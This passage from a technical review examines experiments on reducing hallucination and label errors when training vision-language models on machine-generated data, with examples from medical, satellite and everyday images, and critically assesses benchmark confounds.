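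Yu and colleagues then inserted objects into photographs of scenes where those objects rarely appear, and added a sentence about each one. They wanted to stop the models from describing, for instance, a car on every road. Object errors fell to 16.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 19.3% for mPLUG-Owl. The experiment changed the images as well as the text, so the improvement is not due to better labels alone.

### Fewer errors or less detail?

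A model can make fewer mistakes by giving vaguer descriptions. For example, "vehicles" is less likely to be wrong than "three limousines". KnowAda and HalluciDoctor both delete text from the labels, so a model trained on those labels may learn to include less detail.

Yanuka and colleagues measured coverage alongside contradictions, and their figures partly confirm this objection. Relative to the length of the reference description, LLaVA-7B's false statements fell from 33.2% to 11.2% after training on the adapted human captions, while its true ones fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. The model lost about two thirds of its false statements and one third of its true ones. Shortening descriptions at random would have reduced both by the same proportion, but stopping earlier would also have removed a larger share of the false statements, because errors were more common near the end of a description.

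As a control, the researchers trained LLaVA-7B on captions with random details removed, to test how much the choice of details mattered. The scores below come from Gemini, which compared the trained model's statements with the reference description and was stricter than the human raters.

| Training captions | Contradicted statements | Coverage | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human captions | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
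| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Removing details at random achieved 12.5 points of the 13.5-point reduction. Removing the unknown details instead added only one point to the reduction and about two points of coverage. Most of the benefit evidently came from shorter captions, although Yanuka and colleagues take the difference as proof that unknown details are harmful. The random control may understate the value of choosing which details to remove, because about half of the questions were unknown to LLaVA-7B and random cuts must have removed many of the same details.

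Other comparisons are more favourable to KnowAda. TinyLLaVA made far fewer false statements after training on the adapted Gemini captions, and its coverage stayed the same. With 95,000 examples from PixelProse, a larger set of machine-written captions, PaliGemma's contradictions fell from 44.1% to 35.0% in the automatic scoring, while coverage went from 38.4% to 38.2%. The researchers also tried two alternatives, cutting whole sentences and asking Gemini to simplify the captions without testing the student model. KnowAda balanced accuracy and coverage better than both across the settings tested.

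For HalluciDoctor, Yu and colleagues compared descriptions of similar length, so brevity is unlikely to explain the result. They also tested the trained models on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions on 14 tasks, where saying less brings no advantage. MiniGPT-4 scored higher after training on the cleaned data. The researchers then varied how strict the filter was and measured the average error rate over the three types of error, counted both per sentence and per item mentioned.

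| Minimum agreement to keep a statement | Average error rate | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.7% | 1,149 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739 |

Raising the filter threshold to 0.5 reduced errors and improved the MME score. Above 0.5, the error rate barely changed, but the MME score fell sharply. Yu and colleagues think a very strict filter deletes nearly everything, including most of the correct statements. A developer who measured only hallucination could choose 0.9 without noticing how much skill the student had lost.

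The study did not directly measure coverage, meaning how much of each image the models described. GPT-4 rated how detailed the descriptions were, but it was instructed to give higher scores to longer captions with more content, whether or not that content was true. A separate rating covered accuracy. The student models trained with HalluciDoctor's data had the best combined score, which suggests that they still wrote detailed descriptions.

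### Adding questions about absent objects

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, created LRV-Instruction to teach student models to reject false premises. The dataset contains 400,000 questions and requests, including 180,000 with a false premise. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions and requests from photo captions and object positions, without seeing the photographs. Some of those with a false premise ask about an absent object, such as a hot-air balloon above a tree. Others give a real object the wrong property or change a fact from a news caption or chart. Their answers point out the mistake in at most 30 words.

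Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable. The correct response to a false premise is often simple, and a student model can learn it despite some errors in the labels.

The most informative experiment varied the mix of ordinary questions and questions with a false premise. The student had to answer "yes" or "no".

| Ordinary : false premise | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on false premises | Average |
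|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary | 97% | 5% | 51% |
| 2 : 1 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 1 : 1 | 92% | 85% | 88.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 87% | 86% | 86.5% |
| Only false premises | 10% | 98% | 54% |

When trained on only one type of question, the student gave almost the same answer every time, and its average accuracy was close to guessing. Compared with training on ordinary questions alone, training on an equal mix lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by five points but raised it on questions with false premises by 80 points. No fixed answer could score well on both types, so the student must have used the image or at least the plausibility of the question.

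Results on POPE suggest that a model's ability to reject an absent object depends heavily on how plausible the object is. The researchers replaced the LLaVA data in mPLUG-Owl's training with LRV-Instruction. Accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that usually appear in such scenes. A student model can reject a giraffe in a living room without examining the image closely, but it has to check the image to tell that a cup is missing from a kitchen table. Replacing the data changed the photographs and task types as well as the proportion of false premises.

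Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on LRV-Instruction and found that its descriptions had fewer errors than after training on the original LLaVA data, but also less variety. In one example, the model is asked which city a photograph shows. It answers in two short sentences and gives the country as Malaysia, although the picture is of Singapore. On POPE, the model trained on LRV-Instruction did slightly worse than the one trained on the original LLaVA data, scoring 60.7% against 63.2% on the adversarial questions. Training on false premises therefore does not help every model in every setting, and the 30-word limit probably affects how much a model writes.

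### Questions about the student's own inventions

The objects GPT-4 invents for such questions may not be the ones a student model tends to hallucinate. Hu, Tu and Sang (2024, *Prescribing the Right Remedy*) had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 photographs and checked the descriptions for objects that were not in the images. MiniGPT-4 most often invented clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often invented people and cars. The two models shared only 45% of their 20 most frequently invented objects. The overlap with the objects GPT-4 had invented for LRV-Instruction was 40% for MiniGPT-4 and 20% for mPLUG-Owl.

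Their method, targeted instruction tuning, turns these inventions into training questions. A language model lists the objects in the student's description, and the detector Grounding DINO looks for each one in the photograph. If the description mentions a cloud and the detector finds none, a template produces the question "Is there a cloud in the image?" with a negative answer. Objects it does find become questions with a positive answer. Other templates cover colours, positions and relations.

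MiniGPT-4's average accuracy on POPE was 52.8% before this training, 69.7% after training on LRV-Instruction and 75.8% after training on the targeted questions. The difference between the two datasets was smaller for mPLUG-Owl, which scored 65.3% with LRV-Instruction and 67.0% with the targeted questions. Hu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data on the same photographs, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples each, and MiniGPT-4 again did better with the targeted questions.

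This comparison controls for images and amount of data, but not for wording. POPE's questions take the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the targeted training questions use exactly the same template, while LRV-Instruction phrases its questions in many ways. Part of the targeted data's advantage could therefore come from practice with the test format. Training on questions about random absent objects, written in the same template, would test this.

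On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on questions about whether an object exists rose to 89.3%, compared with 62.3% after LRV-Instruction. But the published accuracy and F1 scores fit a test in which all these questions have the same correct answer, evidently "no". On such a test, a student could score higher by answering "no" more often, without recognising objects any better. On AMBER's questions about relations, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 44.9%.

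Hu and colleagues did not measure coverage. POPE offers some protection against a student that denies everything, because half of the objects in its questions are present in the image. It does not test whether the student still mentions those objects when asked to describe the image.

### False premises in satellite images

Pang, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained VHM, a VLM for remote sensing, partly on questions that do not fit the image. Their honesty dataset, HnstD, has 32,000 ordinary training questions and 13,000 with a false premise. The false-premise questions ask for the colour or position of an absent object, or for the colour of an object in a greyscale image. The researchers chose absent objects following POPE's random, popular and adversarial methods, and checked every question and answer by hand.

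They tested VHM and the general model LLaVA-1.5 on separate questions of the same types.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5 | VHM |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object that is present | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| Colour of an absent object | 23.3% | 93.3% |
| Colour of an object in a greyscale image | 42.0% | 93.0% |
| Position of an object that is present | 61.6% | 76.8% |
| Position of an absent object | 12.0% | 90.7% |
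| Relative position of two objects that are present | 34.7% | 47.5% |
| Relative position when an object is absent | 31.7% | 87.7% |

VHM improved on both ordinary and false-premise questions, so it had not simply learned to refuse. CogVLM, another general model in the comparison, seems to have refused too often. It answered every greyscale question correctly but only 31.3% of the questions about visible colours.

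The table does not isolate the effect of the honesty questions, because VHM also trained on 1.4 million satellite images with captions by Gemini and on other remote-sensing tasks. Pang and colleagues also trained a version on the honesty questions and the other tasks but without the satellite captions. It averaged 61.7% on the honesty test, while an otherwise identical version with the captions averaged 80.5%. By the same calculation, LLaVA-1.5 averages about 48%. Much of VHM's success thus came from learning what satellite images look like, which a student needs to know to recognise that an object is missing.

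Those captions were detailed, but a manual check found that only 82.3% of the information in them was accurate. Pang and colleagues also trained a version of VHM on SkyScript, whose captions are sparser but 96.1% accurate, and gave both versions the same honesty test. The version trained on the detailed captions scored 78.6%, against 65.4% for the SkyScript version, but did about two points worse on general questions about satellite images.

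This seems to conflict with KnowAda, where less detail meant fewer false statements. An important difference is that Pang and colleagues trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model on the captions, so VHM could learn to detect details it had previously missed. They also measured answers to questions instead of free descriptions, and the two caption sets came with different images. Detailed captions may be more useful while a model is still learning to recognise visual details, even if they later cause it to describe too much.

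### An outside test and a second dataset

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RSHallu*, tested VHM on their own set of questions about satellite images, including some with false premises. Remote-sensing experts rated 300 answers from each model and judged 68.3% of VHM's answers free of hallucination, compared with 53.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 44.2% for GeoChat, an earlier remote-sensing model. VHM's advantage over LLaVA-1.5 therefore holds outside VHM's own test, but it is much smaller. On questions about the properties of objects, such as colour and shape, VHM and LLaVA-1.5 both scored about 49%.

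Two newer general models, mPLUG-Owl3 and Qwen2-VL, scored 69.0% and 67.8% overall, about the same as VHM. A developer could have matched VHM's overall result by choosing a better base model, although VHM was clearly ahead on questions about an image's type and resolution.

Zhou and colleagues also built a training set of 15,000 ordinary questions and 15,000 with a false premise. Qwen-VL-Max, a large general model, wrote them from satellite images and detailed expert captions. In a sample of 100, 86% of the answers were correct. The researchers tried several ratios of the two types, and an equal mix worked best, as it had for LRV-Instruction.

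Training Qwen2-VL on this set raised its share of hallucination-free answers from 70.4% to 77.3%. The share rose most for questions about the image as a whole, such as whether it is in colour, from 61.8% to about 90%. For questions about whether an object is present, it rose from 82.4% to about 88%. The student evidently learned a good deal about the properties of satellite images, as well as how to reject a false premise.

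Qwen-VL-Max both wrote the training data and graded these answers, so the student may have benefited from learning its style. But the grader had reference answers written by people, and its overall rating of the untrained Qwen2-VL was close to the experts' rating.

The study's headline improvement of "21.63 percentage points" came from prompting LLaVA-1.5, not from this training. The figure is a relative gain, as the model's score rose from 50.1% to 60.9%, or 10.8 percentage points. The researchers warned the model that a question might mention things not in the image and had it describe the image before answering. For Qwen2-VL, the warning alone raised the share of hallucination-free answers from 70.4% to 74.6%, so training on 30,000 examples gained less than three points more than changing the prompt.

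## Experiments that change the data generator and measure domain accuracy

Researchers can measure how much the generator matters by training copies of the same base model on data from different generators and giving every copy the same test. Most of this work is in medicine and uses four sets of questions. SLAKE and VQA-RAD cover radiology, PathVQA covers pathology, and PMC-VQA has multiple-choice questions about figures from biomedical articles. The first three each have one score for yes/no questions and another for open questions with short answers, so the four sets produce seven scores.

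### One student, several generators

Cheng and colleagues adapted the general model LLaVA-v1.6-8B to biomedicine. Before adaptation, the model averaged 44.7 across seven scores. Training on the LLaVA-Med data, which GPT-4 wrote from text alone, lowered the average to 42.5. Training instead on PubMedVision, which GPT-4V wrote from images and text, raised it to 50.5, and training on AdaMLLM's data, which came from an open synthesiser, raised it to 58.3.

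These figures come from two different training procedures. The first two students learned from captions in one stage and from questions in a second, while the AdaMLLM student learned from both in a single stage. The researchers also trained LLaVA on each dataset using both procedures, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Training data | Captions | Two stages | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 44.7 | 44.7 |
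| LLaVA-Med (GPT-4, text only) | Original | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| AdaMLLM (open synthesiser) | Original | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| PubMedVision (GPT-4V) | Rewritten | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| AdaMLLM (open synthesiser) | Rewritten | 58.6 | 60.3 |

With the same captions and procedure, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher with the synthesiser's data than with GPT-4's, and 5 to 8 points higher than with GPT-4V's. Training in one stage instead of two raised accuracy by another 2 to 5 points with data from any of the generators.

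Llama-3.2-11B, a stronger student, averaged 53.9 before adaptation. Single-stage training lowered the average to 48.8 with the LLaVA-Med data and left it almost unchanged, at 53.7, with PubMedVision. Only the synthesiser's data helped, raising the average to 60.7 with the original captions and 62.0 with the rewritten ones.

### Training without the consistency filter

To test the consistency filter, which keeps a question only if the synthesiser's short and long answers agree, Cheng and colleagues trained LLaVA on unfiltered data. In biomedicine, the model averaged 31.2 with the short answers as labels and 44.4 with the long ones. Both scores are below the base model's 44.7, so the 13.6-point gain disappeared without the filter.

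In food, training on unfiltered data kept about half of the gain from filtered data. The base model averaged 33.8 on four food tests, the students trained on unfiltered data averaged 37.9 (short answers) and 37.6 (long answers), and the student trained on filtered data averaged 42.0. This fits the accuracy ratings, in which annotators scored the unfiltered food answers slightly higher than even the filtered biomedical ones. But the annotators also accepted facts from the recipe that no photograph could show.

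These results do not isolate the effect of false labels, because removing the filter also changed the format of the answers. With filtered data, the student learns to write out its reasoning and then give a short conclusion. Without the filter, the reasoning and the conclusion often contradict each other, so the researchers used one or the other instead of joining them. The unfiltered students also trained on a larger and different set of questions, because the filter discards about 70%, including all the open-ended ones.

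The biomedical scores suggest that format matters. Students trained on the unfiltered short and long answers differed by 13 points, and accuracy can't explain that gap because the two sets of answers had similar accuracy ratings. Training on captions alone also sharply lowered the average, to 26.7, although article captions are mostly correct. A student that has learned to describe every image may stop answering the question.

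Two further runs would have helped to separate the effects: one on filtered questions with only the short answers, and one on a random 30% of the unfiltered questions. Without them, the experiment shows that the filter is useful to a developer using this method, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing errors.

### Less accurate labels, better students

Annotators rated the synthesiser's labels less accurate than its competitors' in every comparison, by 8 to 9 points in biomedicine and 14 points in food. The student models trained on the synthesiser's labels still did better each time.

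Cheng and colleagues attribute this to more varied and more complex tasks. The synthesiser's tasks did score much higher for complexity, but the difference in variety was small. They measured variety as the share of common task types on their list that appeared in 200 examples. The synthesiser scored 58.8% against GPT-4's 47.1%, and 76.5% against GPT-4V's 64.7%. These percentages fit a list of 17 types, although the published one has 20. If the list had 17, the synthesiser covered just two more types in each comparison.

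The list may also favour the synthesiser. It includes logo detection, anomaly detection and weed species recognition, all of which are tasks in *Vision-Flan* (2024), the collection of general images used to train the synthesiser. A generator trained on those tasks is likely to produce more of them, whether or not they improve a medical student model.

Another experiment suggests that much of the gain did not depend on machine-made medical questions. The researchers trained LLaVA on the synthesiser's own training data, which consist mainly of general images, using the same answer format. The biomedical average rose from 44.7 to 49.8. Adding medical images with their captions raised it to 55.3. Replacing the general questions with the synthesiser's medical ones added only 3.0 points of the total 13.6-point gain. In food, the same replacement accounted for 3.4 of the 8.3 points gained.

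The 3.0 points may be an underestimate, because the general data include training questions from VQA-RAD, one of the tests. Even so, if most of the improvement comes from the answer format, practice with varied questions and the captions, moderately inaccurate medical answers can do only limited harm.

Yes/no questions account for almost three quarters of the total gain from the base model to the AdaMLLM student trained on the original captions. The average rose by 23 points on yes/no questions, 8 on multiple-choice questions and 6 on open ones. On the yes/no questions in PathVQA, the base model scored 47.7%, about what guessing would achieve if "yes" and "no" were equally common, and the adapted student scored 79.3%. Some of this improvement must be skill, since guessing would not reach 79%. But the base model may have scored at chance partly because it had little training in answering such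 questions directly, which is quick to learn.

In food, nearly all of the synthesiser's advantage over the fixed rules comes from one test, FoodSeg103, in which the model must choose the foods in a photograph from a list and return them in a set format. LLaVA scored 38.9 on this test before adaptation. After single-stage training, it scored 42.0 with the synthesiser's data and 13.9 with the rule-based data. On the other three tests, it averaged 42.1 with the synthesiser's data and 40.8 with the rule-based data. The model trained on the rule-based data, which was copied from recipes, had learned about as much about food but had apparently lost the ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

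Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesiser had trained on VQA-RAD questions, though not on those in the test. Leaving VQA-RAD out of the average hardly changes the lead of the synthesiser's data over GPT-4's, which goes from 12.2 to 11.9 points with single-stage training. The lead over GPT-4V's data shrinks from 4.8 to 3.1 points. Familiarity with VQA-RAD therefore explains little of the lead over GPT-4's data and perhaps a third of the lead over GPT-4V's.

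Accuracy may still matter. When the synthesiser worked from the rewritten captions, its labels were more accurate and LLaVA did better, but the captions also led to more varied questions. Changing the generator changes the questions, the length of the answers, the number of examples and the errors all at once. Measuring the effect of accuracy alone would require keeping the questions fixed and changing only the answers.

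### Food and remote sensing with stronger students

In food, the benefit disappeared for the strongest student, Llama-3.2-11B, which averaged 48.0 before adaptation and 47.8 after training on the synthesiser's data. Three of its scores rose by 1 to 2.5 points, but its FoodSeg103 score fell from 47.6 to 42.0. Qwen2-VL-2B gained about three points on average but became slightly worse at naming the dish in a photograph.

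The order of training also affected how much the student retained. LLaVA scored 25.3 for writing recipes after a first stage on recipe captions. After a second stage on the synthesiser's questions, its score fell to 16.2, below the base model's 18.6. Single-stage training largely avoided this drop, with a score of 24.8.

For remote sensing, GPT-4o and the synthesiser wrote questions from the same 40,000 captioned images, and the researchers trained each student in a single stage. The table shows scores for the base model, the student trained on GPT-4o's data and the student trained on the synthesiser's data, in that order.

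| Test | LLaVA-v1.6-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRS (type of scene) | 54.3 / 50.3 / 66.9 | 48.9 / 51.2 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 59.3 / 64.9 |
| UC Merced (land use) | 64.9 / 64.5 / 72.1 | 61.0 / 67.0 / 61.8 | 74.2 / 57.6 / 81.5 |
| FloodNet (questions about flooding) | 70.0 / 58.1 / 72.0 | 55.7 / 53.7 / 62.2 | 60.8 / 51.5 / 62.1 |
| NWPU (captions) | 26.1 / 74.2 / 72.1 | 26.0 / 56.7 / 56.0 | 20.8 / 71.9 / 67.8 |

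Training on GPT-4o's data greatly raised the students' caption scores but made all three worse at answering questions about flooding. The higher caption scores are weak evidence about the generator, because every adapted student had trained on captions from the NWPU collection and the test measures how closely a new caption matches the wording of the reference. On the other three tests, GPT-4o's data lowered the average score by 5.4 points for LLaVA and 7.4 for Llama, and raised it by 2.1 for Qwen. The average of all four tests does not show the declines for LLaVA and Llama.

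The land-use scores are also doubtful because the students had probably seen many of the test images, with descriptions, during training. Their training captions came partly from UCM-Captions, and *Semantic-Spatial Feature Fusion with Dynamic Graph Refinement for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2025) reports that this collection uses the images of UC Merced. Cheng and colleagues don't include UC Merced among the partly seen tests. Both generators worked from the same captions, so the overlap gives neither an obvious advantage, but it makes any comparison with the base model unreliable.

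On the two remaining tests, CLRS and FloodNet, the synthesiser's data raised every student's average by five to seven points. This is the most convincing sign of a real gain in remote sensing, although the synthesiser had been trained to classify aerial scenes, a Vision-Flan task of the same kind as CLRS.

### PubMedVision: better data or more data?

Chen and colleagues also compared generators, but they trained a LLaVA-1.5 model, with LLaMA-3-8B as its language model, on general images and added medical data to both training stages, rather than adapting a finished assistant. The averages below cover the four medical question sets, but include only the yes/no questions from SLAKE.

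| Medical data added | Examples (first + second stage) | Average | Average after further training on each test's own training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-Med | 457,000 + 57,000 | 55.6 | 69.8 |
| PubMedVision | 647,000 + 647,000 | 62.7 | 75.8 |

The last column helps rule out the possibility that the student merely learned how to answer test questions. All three students had by then been trained on questions from each test, so they should have been equally familiar with the format. PubMedVision's advantage over no medical data was still 8.9 points, down from 11.7. Cheng and colleagues did not run this check on AdaMLLM.

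PubMedVision also did better than the LLaVA-Med data in all of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, by 5 to 10 points. The two teams, which used different students, therefore agree on the ranking but disagree on whether the LLaVA-Med data help at all. Chen and colleagues mixed the LLaVA-Med data with general training data, which may have kept the student from losing its general skills.

The comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of GPT-4V's access to the image, because PubMedVision also has 11 times as many examples as LLaVA-Med in the second stage. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with equal amounts of data. They took 60,000 figures, described each in four ways and added one set of descriptions at a time to the second stage. The base model's average comes from their main table; the other averages are the means of the four published scores.

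| Descriptions added | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | – |
| Original captions and article text | 50.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4's rewriting, without the image | 53.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4V's description, without the text | 51.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4V's description from image and text | 54.2 | +3.2 |

Giving the generator the article's text improved the student's accuracy more than giving it the image. The text added 2.8 points when GPT-4V generated the data, whereas access to the image added only 0.9 points over GPT-4's rewriting. The original captions did not improve the student's accuracy, which fits the medical experts' view that they were accurate but incomplete and less relevant to the image.

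The yes/no part of VQA-RAD has only 272 questions, so a score of 55% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Averaging over four tests narrows the margin, but an advantage of 0.9 points could still easily be due to chance. The benefit of giving GPT-4 or GPT-4V the text is more credible because it appears with both models.

Quantity had a larger effect than any change of method. When Chen and colleagues used the original captions of the whole dataset in both stages, the average was 57.1, higher than with any of the four small sets or the LLaVA-Med data. The full PubMedVision data raised the average by another 5.6 points, which is the best available estimate of how much GPT-4V's questions and descriptions together added at that scale.

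PMC-VQA showed the largest improvement of the four tests, from 36.4% to 52.7%. Its questions are hard to answer without the image or its caption. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *PMC-VQA* that GPT-4 answered 25.7% correctly from the wording alone, less than the roughly 30% that always choosing option B would give. When GPT-4 also had the original caption, it answered 89.3% correctly. However, PubMedVision takes some of its images from PMC-OA, the collection PMC-VQA was built on. If these include test figures, the student may have learned their captions in training.

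On OmniMedVQA, a benchmark that turns traditional imaging tasks into questions, the average score rose from 48.8 to 65.5 with the LLaVA-Med data and to 75.1 with PubMedVision. Half of PubMedVision's lead came from ultrasound, where the score was 87.4 with PubMedVision and 49.3 with the LLaVA-Med data. For CT and MRI, scores with the two datasets were within about a point of each other. A better generator can therefore raise the average while making almost no difference for the scans a particular hospital uses.

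### When only the final answer counts

More recent experiments train newer student models with reinforcement learning. The student writes out its reasoning and chooses an option, and a program rewards it if the option is correct. The machine-made label is a single letter. The student never sees the generator's explanation, so it cannot learn to repeat details invented there.

*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* compares ways of writing 5,000 multiple-choice questions from article figures. GLM-4.5V, a large open model, generated the questions, which were then used to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The accuracy figures are averages over the four medical question sets and two harder exams.

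| Training questions | Student with 3 billion parameters | Student with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| Written from text alone | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Written from text and image | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| Written from text and image, with detailed quality rules | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| The same, checked by a second model | 55.9 | 57.6 |

For the smaller student, text-only questions produced most of the gain. For the larger one, the quality rules mattered most, including a rule that a question can only be answered by inspecting the image. A second model checked the questions and rejected almost half of them, which added 1.1 points for one student and 0.2 for the other. A search for overlap with the tests found no duplicate images and only 23 of 8,220 test questions with a close match in wording, so familiarity with the tests is a less likely explanation for the gains here than for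 AdaMLLM.

The researchers also used the checked questions for ordinary fine-tuning, with GLM-4.5V's written reasoning as part of the label. The smaller student stayed at 49.1, and the larger one fell from 53.5 to 51.9. The same questions therefore helped or harmed depending on the training method. One possible cause is invented details in the reasoning. Another is that imitating a different model's reasoning disturbs skills the student already has.

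*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the second explanation. It trained the same two students on medical exam questions without images. Fine-tuning on another model's written reasoning lowered the averages to 32.8 and 43.8. These labels could not contain false statements about an image, yet the averages fell much further.

With reinforcement learning, the same text-only questions raised the averages to 53.2 and 54.9, compared with 52.3 and 53.7 from training on about 115,000 machine-made questions with images. A student model cannot learn from text what a pneumothorax looks like, so it must have gained medical knowledge or become better at reasoning through the options. The benchmark scores do not distinguish these gains from improved perception.

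The image questions came from the PMC-VQA training set. The larger student improved from 49.3% to 55.4% on the PMC-VQA test but fell from 65.4% to 57.1% on PathVQA. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the quality of the questions, which GPT-3.5 had written from captions. They had already removed every question that the smaller student failed in all 16 attempts, which should have discarded many false labels and unperceived details but evidently did not prevent the loss of accuracy in pathology.

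### What short answers leave untested

A student can do well on all of these tests and still describe things that are not in the image. For open questions, the medical tests measure recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the student's answer. If the reference is "right lung", a student that answers "There is a mass in the right lung, which has grown since the last scan" receives full marks, even though it invented the comparison with an earlier scan.

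Some tests reward unsupported detail. The recipe test gives the student a photograph and compares its answer with the full recipe, including ingredients and steps that the photograph doesn't show, so a student that correctly guesses the oven temperature scores higher than one that describes only the visible dish.

Abstention earns nothing in these scores either, so the blind guessing that comes from training on invisible details can raise a benchmark score.

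GPT-4's rewritten captions show how this could mislead a developer. They raised the average by 2.3 points, although GPT-4 had never seen the images and, in the published example, it added a claim that the treatment had succeeded. To find out whether the student had learned to make such claims, Chen and colleagues would have had to ask it for free-form descriptions of new scans and check each statement against the image.

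## Experiments on the share of wrong labels and on adding human labels

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of wrong labels by changing only the answers to questions about everyday images. Wrong labels lowered the student's scores sharply, but it seemed to keep most of its underlying ability. Experiments on medical images are less encouraging, because a generator tends to make the same mistake on similar images.

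### Replacing correct answers with wrong ones

The student followed the LLaVA-1.5 design, with a CLIP encoder and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After the usual caption training, Gou and colleagues trained it on 100,000 instruction examples. For a chosen share of these, GPT-4o received the image, the question and the correct answer, and had to write a wrong answer that would seem plausible to anyone who had not seen the image. For example, a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich, "no" became "yes", and multiple-choice answers changed to a different letter.

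The table gives the average of 11 benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 wrong examples | 39.1 |
| The same mixture, with 1.4% of the model's weights disabled afterwards | 57.1 |

Leaving out 60,000 examples lowered the score by 2.4 points, while mislabelling them lowered it by 22.6. A developer who could identify the wrong labels would therefore do far better to delete those examples than to keep them, even if that removed more than half the data. At lower error rates, wrong labels also did more harm than missing examples on most of the benchmarks.

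In another experiment, Gou and colleagues kept the labels correct for one type of task and corrupted labels for the others. When short-answer questions kept their correct labels, the student did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained entirely on correct data, even though 60% of the other labels were wrong. They found the same for multiple-choice questions and conversations. The student had apparently learned to answer wrongly only in the formats where the labels were wrong.

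If medical models behave in the same way, the usual short-answer tests could miss the damage done by invented details in long descriptions.

### Why yes/no questions suffered most

The average also hides large differences between types of question. The following scores come from a student trained with half of its labels wrong.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | All labels correct | Half of the labels wrong |
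|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception (out of 2,000) | Yes/no | 1,480 | 668 |
| POPE | Yes/no | 84.3 | 62.9 |
| GQA | Short answer | 59.2 | 41.9 |
| OKVQA | Short answer | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| SEED-Bench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 75.5 | 74.0 |

POPE and the two parts of MME make up three of the 11 scores but account for just over half of the total loss. Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this. Suppose a question has k possible answers, a share c of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers. The correct answer is still the most common label as long as

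$$1 - c > \frac{c}{k-1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

The limit on the share of wrong labels is 50% for a yes/no question and 75% for a question with four options. When half of the labels are wrong, yes/no labels carry no information. On a four-option question, the correct letter still has 50% of the labels and each wrong letter has about 17%, so a student that gives its most probable answer is right.

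When 60% of the yes/no labels are wrong, a student model that fits them well should give the wrong answer more often than the right one. To give the wrong answer reliably, it has to recognise the right one, which may be one reason the damage proved easy to undo.

### Repairing the student

Gou and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for the wrong answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They selected the weights that ranked in the top 20% for wrong examples but not in the top 22% for correct ones. These were 1.4% of all weights, and setting them to zero raised the average from 39.1 to 57.1.

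This result is more useful as evidence about the nature of the damage than as a practical remedy, because the calculation requires a second model trained only on correct data, and a developer who had one would not need to repair the first. The researchers also kept enlarging the selection until the score improved markedly, so the figure of 57.1 may be somewhat inflated.

Further training on correct examples is more practical. As few as 20,000 improved every damaged model, and with more, scores soon approached those of a model trained only on correct data. Student models first trained on corrupted data and then on a selected set of examples also did better than those trained on the selected set alone.

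A developer still has to find the correct examples in a flawed dataset. Gou and colleagues showed the student damaged by wrong labels an image, a question and the label, asked "Is the response correct?" and used the probability of its reply as a score. In a dataset with 50% wrong labels, they set the threshold so that a quarter of the correct examples passed. More than 90% of the examples that passed were correct. Further training on the selected examples raised the student's average from 49.1 to 60.2, close to the 61.7 of the model trained on correct data. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, could not pick out correct examples this way.

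Surprisingly, students trained on some wrong labels were better at spotting them than a student trained only on correct ones. The explanation starts from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x,q,y) = 1 - c\,\frac{P(y\mid x,q,\text{wrong})}{P(y\mid x,q)}$$

Here x is the image, q the question, y the label and c the share of wrong labels. The numerator is the probability of y when the model has to give a wrong answer, and the denominator is the probability of y overall. If c = 0.5 and a label has a probability of 30% as a deliberate wrong answer and 16% overall, the probability that it is correct is 1 − 0.5 × 0.30/0.16, or about 6%. After even a little training on wrong labels, the student had learned what wrong answers look like, and the numerator rose sharply while the denominator rose only a little.

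The student may, however, have learned to recognise how GPT-4o falsifies an answer. GPT-4o had the correct answer and deliberately gave a different one. When a generator misreads a scan, the error is unintended, and a student that misreads scans in the same way has no basis for rejecting it.

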